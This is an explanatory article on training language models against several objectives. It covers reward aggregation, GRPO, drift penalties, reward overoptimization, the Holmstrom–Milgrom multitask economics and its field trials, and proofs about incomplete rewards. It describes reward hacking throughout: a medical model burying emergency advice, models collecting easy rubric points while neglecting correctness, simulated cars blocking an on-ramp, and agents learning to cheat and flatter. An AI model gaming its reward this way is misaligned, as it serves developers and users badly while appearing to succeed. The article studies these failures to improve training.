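# Training AI on several goals when some are checked better than others

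## How several goals become one training reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, once the model can already follow instructions, and they usually want several things from the model at once. A medical assistant, for example, should give correct advice, cover the important points, keep the patient safe, and be concise. Each of these is an objective, meaning something the developer wants from the output, whether or not anyone measures it. But the training algorithm needs a single score for each answer, so developers have to decide what to measure, who or what measures it, and how to combine the results. Any of these decisions can make the model do worse on an objective.

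The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, usually choices between two answers to the same question, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores higher. Where answers can be checked mechanically, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether a response meets a stated criterion, such as matching the known solution to an arithmetic problem. Medicine has no such answer key, so developers there often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have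 another language model grade each response against it.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A baby that young with a fever needs a doctor the same day. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it is in effect a rule that gives every possible response a probability. In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to the same question. Here it writes four, and each gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for correctness, completeness (the share of useful topics it covers), safety (whether it lists the signs that call for an ambulance) and brevity. The numbers are invented, but the categories are close to real ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, labels its criteria by accuracy, completeness, communication quality and two other headings, as *OpenAIs HealthBench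 in Action* (2025) describes.

| Answer | Correctness (weight 0.4) | Completeness (0.3) | Safety (0.2) | Brevity (0.1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long; covers everything; says to see a doctor today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.10 |
| Short; says to see a doctor today | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| Long; thorough home-care tips and warning signs; no doctor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.37 |
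| Short; says not to worry | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.46 |

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the four scores into one reward. Here it is a weighted sum, the usual form of scalarization (aggregation into a single number). Rubric rewards mostly work the same way. The standard version, given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), adds up the weights of the criteria that a response meets, counts penalties as negative, and divides by the total of the positive weights. The weights can be odd. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model in simulated consultations, gives case management three ninths of its main score, diagnosis two ninths and history-taking one ninth. *CLR-voyance* (2026), another clinical system, adds its rubric score to separate rewards for layout at equal weight, so a correctly formatted response gains as much for its format as it could for meeting every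 clinical criterion.

The last column of the table comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind many of the experiments in this field, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer only with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.27, which gives the long correct answer an advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.27, or about 1.10. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest, and it limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the sentence that sends the baby to a doctor gets the same credit as the paragraph about choosing a thermometer.

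Answers can also get the same summed reward for different reasons. A correct answer with no other merit scores 0.4, as does a wrong answer that is complete and short (0.3 + 0.1). *GDPO* (2026) found that GRPO applied to summed rewards can give different combinations of scores the same advantage, and proposed standardizing each score separately before adding them.

An answer's advantage also depends on the other answers in its group. If the policy had written two answers like the third row and two like the fourth, none of the four would have included the referral to a doctor. The mean reward would have been 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the two long answers would have had an advantage of +1, nearly as much as the best answer in the table. Training would then have made long answers with no referral more likely.

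### The penalty for drift

Most RLHF systems subtract something from the reward when the policy moves away from the model it started as. In the form that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use, the penalized reward is

R − β · log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

where β sets the strength. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.23 of its reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of drift.

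The penalty is often the only part of the training that protects qualities nobody measures, because staying close to the starting model preserves some of those it already had. But it discourages good and bad changes alike. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. Training for long reasoning is a partial exception. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty because its designers expect the policy to move far from where it began.

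### Three ways an objective can lose out

The simplest is that the reward leaves the objective out. Such an objective is called unmonitored, while one that the reward measures and counts is monitored. In the table above, for example, nothing depends on whether the advice to see a doctor comes in the first line or the fortieth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows a real case, in which a trained model responding to an emergency doesn't say to call 911 until more than 2,000 characters into its reply. That model's medical rubrics had no criterion against burying the advice. They also had none against recommending a needless high-risk test, so recommending one did not lower the reward.

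An objective can also be weakly checked, meaning that it counts in the reward but the judge measures it with systematic errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a case from medical training, called "vacuous credit", in which judges gave high marks on a criterion even when the response lacked the information or action that the criterion required. Random errors mostly add noise to the reward, but an error that always favours the same kind of answer pushes the model towards giving it. Every source of scores has some such weakness. According to Shen and colleagues, rule-based verifiers are precise in their own domain but leave loopholes in format or test cases, learned reward models are the easiest to exploit, and language-model judges can reward verbosity or flattery.

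Finally, an objective can lose out because it is harder to achieve than the others. This is easier to miss, because the measurement may be perfect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a medical rubric can give the same weight to a correct triage decision and a reminder to drink fluids, though the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have and the reminder takes almost none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training AI agents, describes the same problem in a reward with five terms. One term was for correctness, and the others were for behaviour such as grounding answers in retrieved material and avoiding redundant steps. The model could score on the behaviour terms even when its answer was wrong, and this was often easier than answering correctly, so it could collect those points and neglect correctness.

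Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is the sum of each criterion's weight times the probability of meeting it. If the fluids reminder and the correct triage decision each have a weight of 0.1, raising the chance of the reminder from 30% to 95% adds 0.065 to the expected reward, while raising the chance of a correct triage decision from 5% to 10% adds 0.005. GRPO makes this imbalance worse. If the policy gets the triage right 5% of the time and writes eight answers per question, about two in three groups of answers contain no correct decision, and in those groups the triage criterion has no effect on which answers training favours.

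These problems need different fixes. A more careful judge won't help with an objective that no criterion mentions, and neither a better judge nor a longer rubric changes how many points a triage decision already in the rubric is worth. To fix that, the developer has to change the weights or the aggregation rule, or train until the hard skill starts to appear.

### When objectives compete

Early in training, a policy gives many answers that are poor in several respects, and making them less likely can raise every score or at least lower none. In the table, the short referral beats the short reassurance on correctness and safety and ties with it on the other two objectives. Choosing between the two correct answers does involve a trade-off, because one is more complete and the other is shorter. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when the policy reaches the Pareto front, the set of policies that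 cannot improve on one measured objective without losing on another. An unmonitored objective can fall even when the policy is far from the front, because nothing in the reward penalizes the drop.

Objectives compete most obviously for length, since each extra warning makes an answer less brief. They also compete for computation, including reasoning steps, tool calls and the capacity of the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* reports a suggestive result on capacity, though from an earlier stage of training. Mixing code into a small model's mathematical training text lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 20.5% to 17.6%, and the paper conjectures that the model was too small to absorb both. But whether the two subjects competed depended on the test, because the same mixture raised the model's score from 11.4% to 19.7% when it could write programs to solve the problems.

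Finally, objectives compete for probability because the probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one. An answer that suits one objective can become more likely only if other answers become less likely. A drift penalty tightens this constraint by limiting the policy's total change.

In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between objectives broke down during training. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with an extra reward for short answers. In the first 20 steps, the length scores closely tracked the main score on every task except writing, partly because failing answers could not receive the full length reward. By the end, all the sampled answers were correct for about one mathematics problem in six, so only length ranked them. Standardizing the rewards within each group of answers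 then magnified trivial differences. Among eight correct answers, one whose length score was 0.01 below the rest could be penalized more than a wrong answer in a group that is half right and half wrong. Dropping the extra rewards, which for writing also included a reward model's score, raised the mathematics results by 7.9 points and lowered the writing results by 5.3.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

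The score used in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the developer wants. To find out what training achieved, researchers need a reference evaluation, a better or broader judgement that they keep out of training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while moving away from what the developer wants. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. A model that hacks its reward may still do well on new examples by that measure, because the measure itself is flawed.

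The problems a reference evaluation can detect depend on its design. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the same answers twice with the same rubric, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of three stronger models that must all agree on each criterion. A gap between the two scores suggests errors in checking, but the comparison cannot reveal an objective missing from the rubric, because neither score measures it. To find missing objectives, researchers need different criteria, such as the physician-written ones that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* held back from training.

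*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of the problem. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against smaller reward models that had learned from the gold model's choices. As training raised the smaller model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and more data.

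Later work tested remedies and looked for the same pattern in other training methods. Coste and colleagues made the setting more realistic by mislabelling a quarter of the preference data, and trained five reward models instead of one. They used the lowest of the five scores, or subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed. Either method prevented the fall in quality when combined with a small drift penalty. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as strong to do the same, and the policy ended up noticeably worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality also rises and then falls as the policy drifts in methods that train no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards. These studies all track overall quality, so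 they show that it fell but not which objective got worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory and their experiments, the achievable gain over the starting model grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the drift the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimizing the reward model. Adding data raises this limit slowly. By this formula, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about a fifth.

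## Workers with two tasks: the economic model and its field tests

Economists have modeled how a well-checked objective can gain at the expense of a badly checked one. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by scores would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, the opponents can be right even if the tests measure the tested skills perfectly.

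### How much to pay for the measurable task

A worker puts effort a into task 1 and effort b into task 2. The employer gets a benefit B(a, b), and the worker bears a cost C(a, b), which covers tiredness and boredom minus any pleasure the work gives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still puts some effort into both tasks.

The employer's measure of task 1 equals *a* plus a random error with mean zero and variance *s1*². The employer has no measure of task 2, so pay is a fixed sum plus *p* for each unit of measured performance on task 1. The worker's income then depends partly on luck, which a risk-averse worker dislikes. If *r* is the strength of that dislike, the risk costs the worker the equivalent of ½·*r*·*p*²·*s1*² in money.

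Pay only moves money from the employer to the worker, so the best p is the one that maximizes their joint gain:

B(a, b) − C(a, b) − ½·r·p²·s1²

The solution needs a few more symbols. B1 and B2 are the benefits of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2, and C1 and C2 are the worker's costs for that extra effort. C11 is the rate at which C1 rises as the worker does more of task 1, and C22 is the corresponding rate for task 2. C12 is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the worker's time or attention, and negative if doing one makes the other easier.

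The worker adds effort to task 1 until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it, so C1 = p. Task 2 brings no extra pay, so the worker stops where C2 = 0. When a rises by one small unit, b must change by −C12/C22 to keep C2 at zero. With that adjustment, C1 rises by D = C11 − C12²/C22. A small increase in p therefore raises a by 1/D times that increase.

Each extra unit of a brings a joint gain of B1 − p, its benefit minus its cost, but the change in b takes away B2·C12/C22. At the best p, the net gain from raising the reward slightly equals the extra cost of risk:

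(B1 − p − B2·C12/C22) / D = r·p·s1²

Solving for p gives the best reward:

p = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of task 1 minus the damage that rewarding it does to task 2. The denominator reduces the reward further if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The formula holds as long as the worker puts some effort into both tasks.

### An example without risk

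Suppose the worker is indifferent to risk, so r = 0 and the denominator equals 1. Suppose also that the cost of effort is ½a² + ½b² + 0.6ab − a − b, and that each unit of a is worth 1 to the employer and each unit of b is worth 1.5. Then C22 is 1, C12 is 0.6, and the best reward for a unit of a is 1 − 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, a tenth of what that unit is worth to the employer.

| Reward per unit of a | Effort on a | Effort on b | Joint gain |
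|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2.188 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 2.195 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.000 |

If the employer pays the full value of a, the worker gives up b entirely and the joint gain is lower than under a fixed wage. Even the best reward for a improves on a fixed wage by less than 0.01. Measuring b would help far more. An employer who could pay 1 for each unit of a and 1.5 for each unit of b would get efforts of 0.78 and 2.03 and a joint gain of 3.32. In this example, a good measure of b would be worth up to 1.1.

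The best reward for a is sensitive to the numbers. If a unit of b were worth 2, the reward would be −0.2, so the employer should charge the worker for doing more of a, even though a is useful. If instead the tasks helped each other, with C12 at −0.6, the reward would be 1.9, nearly twice what a unit of a is worth.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where the best bonus for the measured task is zero. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The builder cares only about the total effort, not how it is divided between the two, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, so a fixed fee is best even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. They offer this as a reason that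 contracts for home remodelling rarely include such bonuses, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and check quality standards, often do.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, besides lowering rewards, an employer can forbid competing activities, such as private business during office hours, and that this makes most sense when the main job is hard to measure. The employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone with weak ones. They concede that splitting the work may be impossible when the employer wants both speed and quality from the same piece of work.

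### Output and defects in Chinese factories

The model predicts that paying for one task will reduce effort on a competing task that nobody measures. To test this, researchers have to measure the second task without the workers knowing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues did so in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), with 126 workers who packaged or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five factories in Fujian, China. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products for quality and kept no record of who had made each one. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker.

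Each session began with a baseline round. Half the workers then received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received one that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped in the next round. The target averaged 24% above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

Workers produced 25.6% more than at baseline with the bonus and 9.4% more with the encouraging letter. The bonus also raised the defect rate by 72.4% relative to the letter, as estimated from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every record. They report that its size made no difference. The raw defect rate averaged 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a smaller difference that falls just short of the usual threshold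 for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The encouraging letter increased output without a significant change in defects, so these workers could produce more without doing worse work. In AI training terms, they had not reached the Pareto front. Quality fell with the bonus, which paid only for quantity.

Among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers already paid by the piece, output rose by 3.7% and the defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. If the model is right, these workers had also let quality slip before the experiment. Comparing the two groups' defect rates could not confirm this, because the groups made different products.

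These results support the model's account of how workers respond. They give less support to its case for weak incentives, because output still rose after the researchers subtracted the defects. The experiment did not measure how much a defect costs the factory, so we can't tell from it whether the bonus was a bad idea.

Earlier experiments had often found no trade-off. Hossain and List, working in one of the same factories on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, found that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) found better work under piece rates than under a flat wage, the opposite of the standard prediction. Hong and colleagues think many workers in such studies protected quality because they knew someone was watching and wanted to keep a good reputation. They cite an experiment in which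 an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Trials have also addressed the dispute over teachers' pay. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, Andrabi and Brown (2022) randomly assigned 234 private schools in Pakistan to one of three pay schemes. Some schools gave every teacher a 5% raise. Others gave raises of 0 to 10%, based on either a manager's rating or how much the teacher's pupils had improved on tests. Both performance schemes ranked teachers within their school and gave the same spread of raises, so they differed only in what they measured.

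Test scores rose by 0.09 standard deviations whether teachers' pay depended on test scores or on managers' ratings. But pay for test scores also reduced pupils' love of learning, as measured by a questionnaire, and made them more likely to say they wanted to change schools. Recordings of lessons showed five times as much class time spent on test preparation, and more yelling. Pay based on managers' ratings had a small positive effect on pupils' social and emotional development.

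Andrabi and Brown also tried to separate noise, where pay depends on things the teacher can't control, from distortion, where the measure rewards some parts of the job far more than they are worth. Within the schools that used managers' ratings, test scores were lower where teachers thought their manager judged effort inaccurately, by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived noise. Where managers had set goals about test scores before the trial began, linking pay to their ratings raised test scores but harmed pupils' social and emotional development. So a human judge with a narrow idea of good teaching can cause the same distortion as a test.

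The results of this trial are consistent with the model about distortion but suggest a different remedy. Basing pay on a broader judgement worked better than giving everyone the same raise, at least with competent managers. For the worst fifth of managers, the researchers could not rule out that the scheme had no effect.

An earlier trial in Kenya fits the model less well. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 primary schools. Half of the schools could win prizes for their teachers, such as suits and tea sets, if their pupils did well in district exams. The prizes were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, the scoring formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed an exam.

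By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula. About two thirds of that gain came from getting more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams, which is much easier than teaching them more. The dropout rate did not change. Scores on the exams themselves rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. On a separate test with no prizes attached, the estimated effect was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a similar gain.

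Teachers found easy ways to raise the score, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that anything else got worse. Teachers' attendance, homework and teaching methods stayed about the same. One likely reason is that the extra exam preparation took place in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, so it did not displace lessons, whereas in the Pakistani schools it took up class time. In the model's terms, C12 was probably close to zero in Kenya and positive in Pakistan.

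C12 may even be negative in some schools, meaning that effort on one task makes effort on the other easier. Glewwe and colleagues describe a trial in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman in which paying teachers for test scores also improved results in subjects that earned no bonus, and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. They caution that some of those questions were multiple choice, so better exam technique might explain part of the gain.

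### From workers to models

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI developers face the same problem as these employers. A reward function resembles an incomplete contract, because its designers cannot foresee every situation or specify everything they want. For example, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but hard to reward it for helping other drivers so that traffic flows. The designer may therefore do better to reward speed less strongly than they could, and in some cases to leave an easily measured result out of the reward altogether. Wang and Huang have since adapted the 1991 model to AI agents. The economist Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, similarly argues that training whole models on narrow targets such as user approval and task completion may be producing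 a distorted kind of intelligence.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system and its designer can have a conflict like the one between a worker and an employer. They acknowledge the objection that workers have interests of their own, so employers must pay them to do what they would not otherwise do, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But they argue that the designer can only supply a stated reward, and if this differs from what the designer wants, a system that earns a high reward can still serve the designer badly.

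The formula's risk aversion term, r, has no counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward regardless of how much it varies. With r = 0, the denominator is 1, so noise in the measure does not affect the best reward. The damage to task 2 remains, as in the worked example.

Random errors also tend to average out during training. If a judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 10,000 answers has an error of about 0.002. Averaging does not shrink systematic errors. If a reward model has learned from chance patterns in its training data to overrate long answers, it will keep overrating them however many it scores.

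Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can accommodate this kind of error. They point out that risk aversion is not essential to their results, and that a measure the worker can manipulate can have the same effect as a noisy one. In a simple version, the worker can inflate the measure by an amount m at a cost of m²/(2k), where a larger k means the measure is easier to inflate. At a reward of p, the worker inflates it by k·p, which wastes ½·k·p². This waste has the same form as the cost of risk, with k in place of r·s1², so the formula for the best reward still holds with that substitution. The easier a measure is to inflate, the less the employer should pay for it. With k = 2, the best reward in the worked example falls from 0.1 to about 0.04.

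The cost of checking matters for the same reason. A developer can reduce the effect of random errors by scoring more answers with the same cheap judge, but reducing systematic errors requires a better judge, which can be expensive. Checking a triage decision may take a doctor's time, for example, whereas a program can check an arithmetic answer at almost no cost. The worked example suggests that paying for a better judge may still be a better use of money than finely adjusting the weight on whatever is already easy to check.

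Effort is the hardest part of the economic model to apply to AI training. An AI model doesn't get tired or bored, so C12 has to come from limits that the objectives share, such as answer length and model capacity. Allowing longer answers, for example, would reduce the competition between objectives, much as evening classes did in Kenya. Shared skills can also make one objective help another. A model that learns to reason better about diagnoses may also become better at recognizing emergencies, in which case a strong reward for correct diagnoses would improve safety too.

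The 1991 model also treats the cost of effort as fixed. It can change during training, as it did in the experiment by Leng, Si and colleagues when brevity and quality stopped going together. A weight that is harmless at first may therefore become harmful by the end.

A developer also cannot always weaken an incentive by making the reward smaller. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so multiplying every reward by 0.1 leaves the advantages unchanged. The developer can give one measured objective less weight relative to the others, but this does not help if the neglected objective is not in the reward. The remaining options are to stop training earlier or to strengthen the drift penalty, which has the effect of a weak incentive because it limits every change to the model.

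Observation alone does not restrain a model in training, though it seems to have restrained the workers and referees, who kept up the quality of work that others could see even when it earned them nothing. Reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the reward and any penalties that the developer adds to it. An evaluation kept out of the reward and penalties can lead the developer to stop training or change the reward, but it has no effect on training until the developer acts on it.

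## Proofs about AI agents trained on an incomplete reward

The 1991 model describes a worker who finds effort tiring and dislikes risk. AI researchers have proved related results about a system that maximizes its reward when the reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. Their proofs compare a behaviour's proxy reward, which is used in training, with its true reward, the score the designer would give if they could measure everything they cared about and weigh it correctly.

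### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable because, although the robot may ignore the kitchen, it never gets more reward by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

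The first proxy is unhackable only because this robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, earns no proxy reward and is worth 1. Switching from the kitchen to the attic then raises the proxy reward but lowers the value to the owner, so the proxy is hackable.

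Language models are policies of this probabilistic kind. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If neither condition holds, some small change in how often the policy does each thing raises one reward and lowers the other, because average reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. This is true even among policies that already earn nearly the maximum proxy reward. However, useful unhackable proxies exist when the policy has to come from a finite list, as in the yes-or-no version of the robot, apart from an exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

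Nearly every real proxy is hackable by this standard, but training may never find the harmful change of policy. The definition also counts changes that nobody would worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable because of a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to learn such a policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

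### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A more practical test is whether training makes the policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of hackability to just two policies, the trained one and a reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a similar comparison in a new definition of reward hacking. It counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

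A strong correlation doesn't rule this out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Probability at the start | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At the start, average quality is 0.743, and the correlation between quality and proxy reward is 0.88. The correlation is high because the starting policy hardly ever gives answer C, which has the highest proxy reward but low quality. A policy that fully optimizes the proxy always gives C, so average quality falls to 0.4.

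Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain from training. If c is the correlation, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)) / c

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. Like the KL divergence, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures drift, but it rises much faster when the policy often gives answers that used to be rare. For a policy that always gives one answer, it equals 1/p − 1, where p is that answer's original probability, which is about 1 for answer A and 49 for answer C. Always giving A raises the proxy by 0.97 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55. Always giving C raises the proxy more, by 1.25, but the formula guarantees only that any true loss is at most 2.4. A training penalty based on the square-root term would therefore favour A.

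Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in five settings, most of which earlier researchers had used to demonstrate reward hacking. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward in all five settings. In the language-model setting, where a large reward model supplied the true reward, the score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with the best χ² penalty and to 16.8 with the usual KL penalty.

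### When resources are limited

These definitions cover any kind of flaw in a reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies rewards that leave out some objectives. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. The AI system's reward includes only J of these attributes, where J < L. Every attribute uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible value, or floor. The system keeps changing the world until its reward approaches the maximum.

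One of their examples is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The reward includes only the first two. In their simulation, total utility rises at first and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the reward includes.

If the system settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute a little more, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and earn a higher reward. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), illustrates this with two attributes, x and y. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the reward is x alone. The best feasible state has both attributes at 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. The state that maximizes the reward depends on how far y can fall:

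| Floor for y | Final x | Final y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 adds only 0.07 to x, but the system still makes the trade, because y costs it nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can happen for any incomplete reward that rises with the attributes it includes, under two conditions. The main one is that, for every utility level u, the set of states within the resource limit that have utility of at least u is compact. Here, that means moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or takes utility below u. The other condition is that at least one attribute the reward omits has a low enough minimum value.

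These conditions suffice for any u, however low. Because the set of states with utility u or above is compact, one of its states has the highest reward in the set. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly from that state, and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, gives a new state with a higher reward. The new state must therefore lie outside the set, with utility below u. A system that keeps approaching the maximum reward eventually passes the highest reward available at utility u or above, and from then on utility stays below u. Since this is true for every u, the system can push utility below any level if the floors are low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete reward that a system can maximize while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

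Neth raises two objections. First, the theorem does not show that utility falls in any particular world, because a floor may stop the damage early. With a floor of 0, a system that starts with x and y both at 2 ends with a utility of 4.25, up from 4. Second, compactness excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although incomplete rewards can do harm under those functions too. Neth prefers a condition based on the idea that the best feasible states don't have every unmentioned attribute at its minimum.

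A reward that includes every attribute can also fail if its weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a reward that rises with every attribute can still lead to any point on the Pareto front, including the one people like least. In Neth's example, weights of 19 on x and 1 on y reduce y to 0, as would leaving y out of the reward if its floor were 0. But weights of 3 and 1 give a utility of 6.23, not far below the maximum of 6.64. The theorem shows that bad weights exist, but not how likely a developer is to choose them.

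### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the system hold fixed the attributes that the reward leaves out, which limits side effects. Any gain in a suitable reward is then a gain in utility. If x and y both start at 2 and y has to stay there, x can rise to 4, for a utility of 6. The drift penalty in RLHF is a crude version of this remedy.

The second remedy is to update the reward as the world changes. At regular intervals, the designer rewards the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. For example, if x is 4 and y is 1, a unit of resource adds eight times as much utility when spent on y, so the designer should reward y until the two are about equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility rises at each step if the steps are small and the system doesn't waste resources. Combining the remedies leads to the best feasible state.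 In each round, the designer rewards only the most and least valuable attributes at the margin, and the system holds the others fixed.

Both remedies still require some knowledge of the missing objectives. In the first, the system must identify what to hold fixed, and in the second, the designer must identify which attribute matters most at the moment. The designer has to make this judgement only between rounds of training, so a developer could use a slow reference evaluation that would cost too much to run on every answer.

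### Effort on unmonitored objectives

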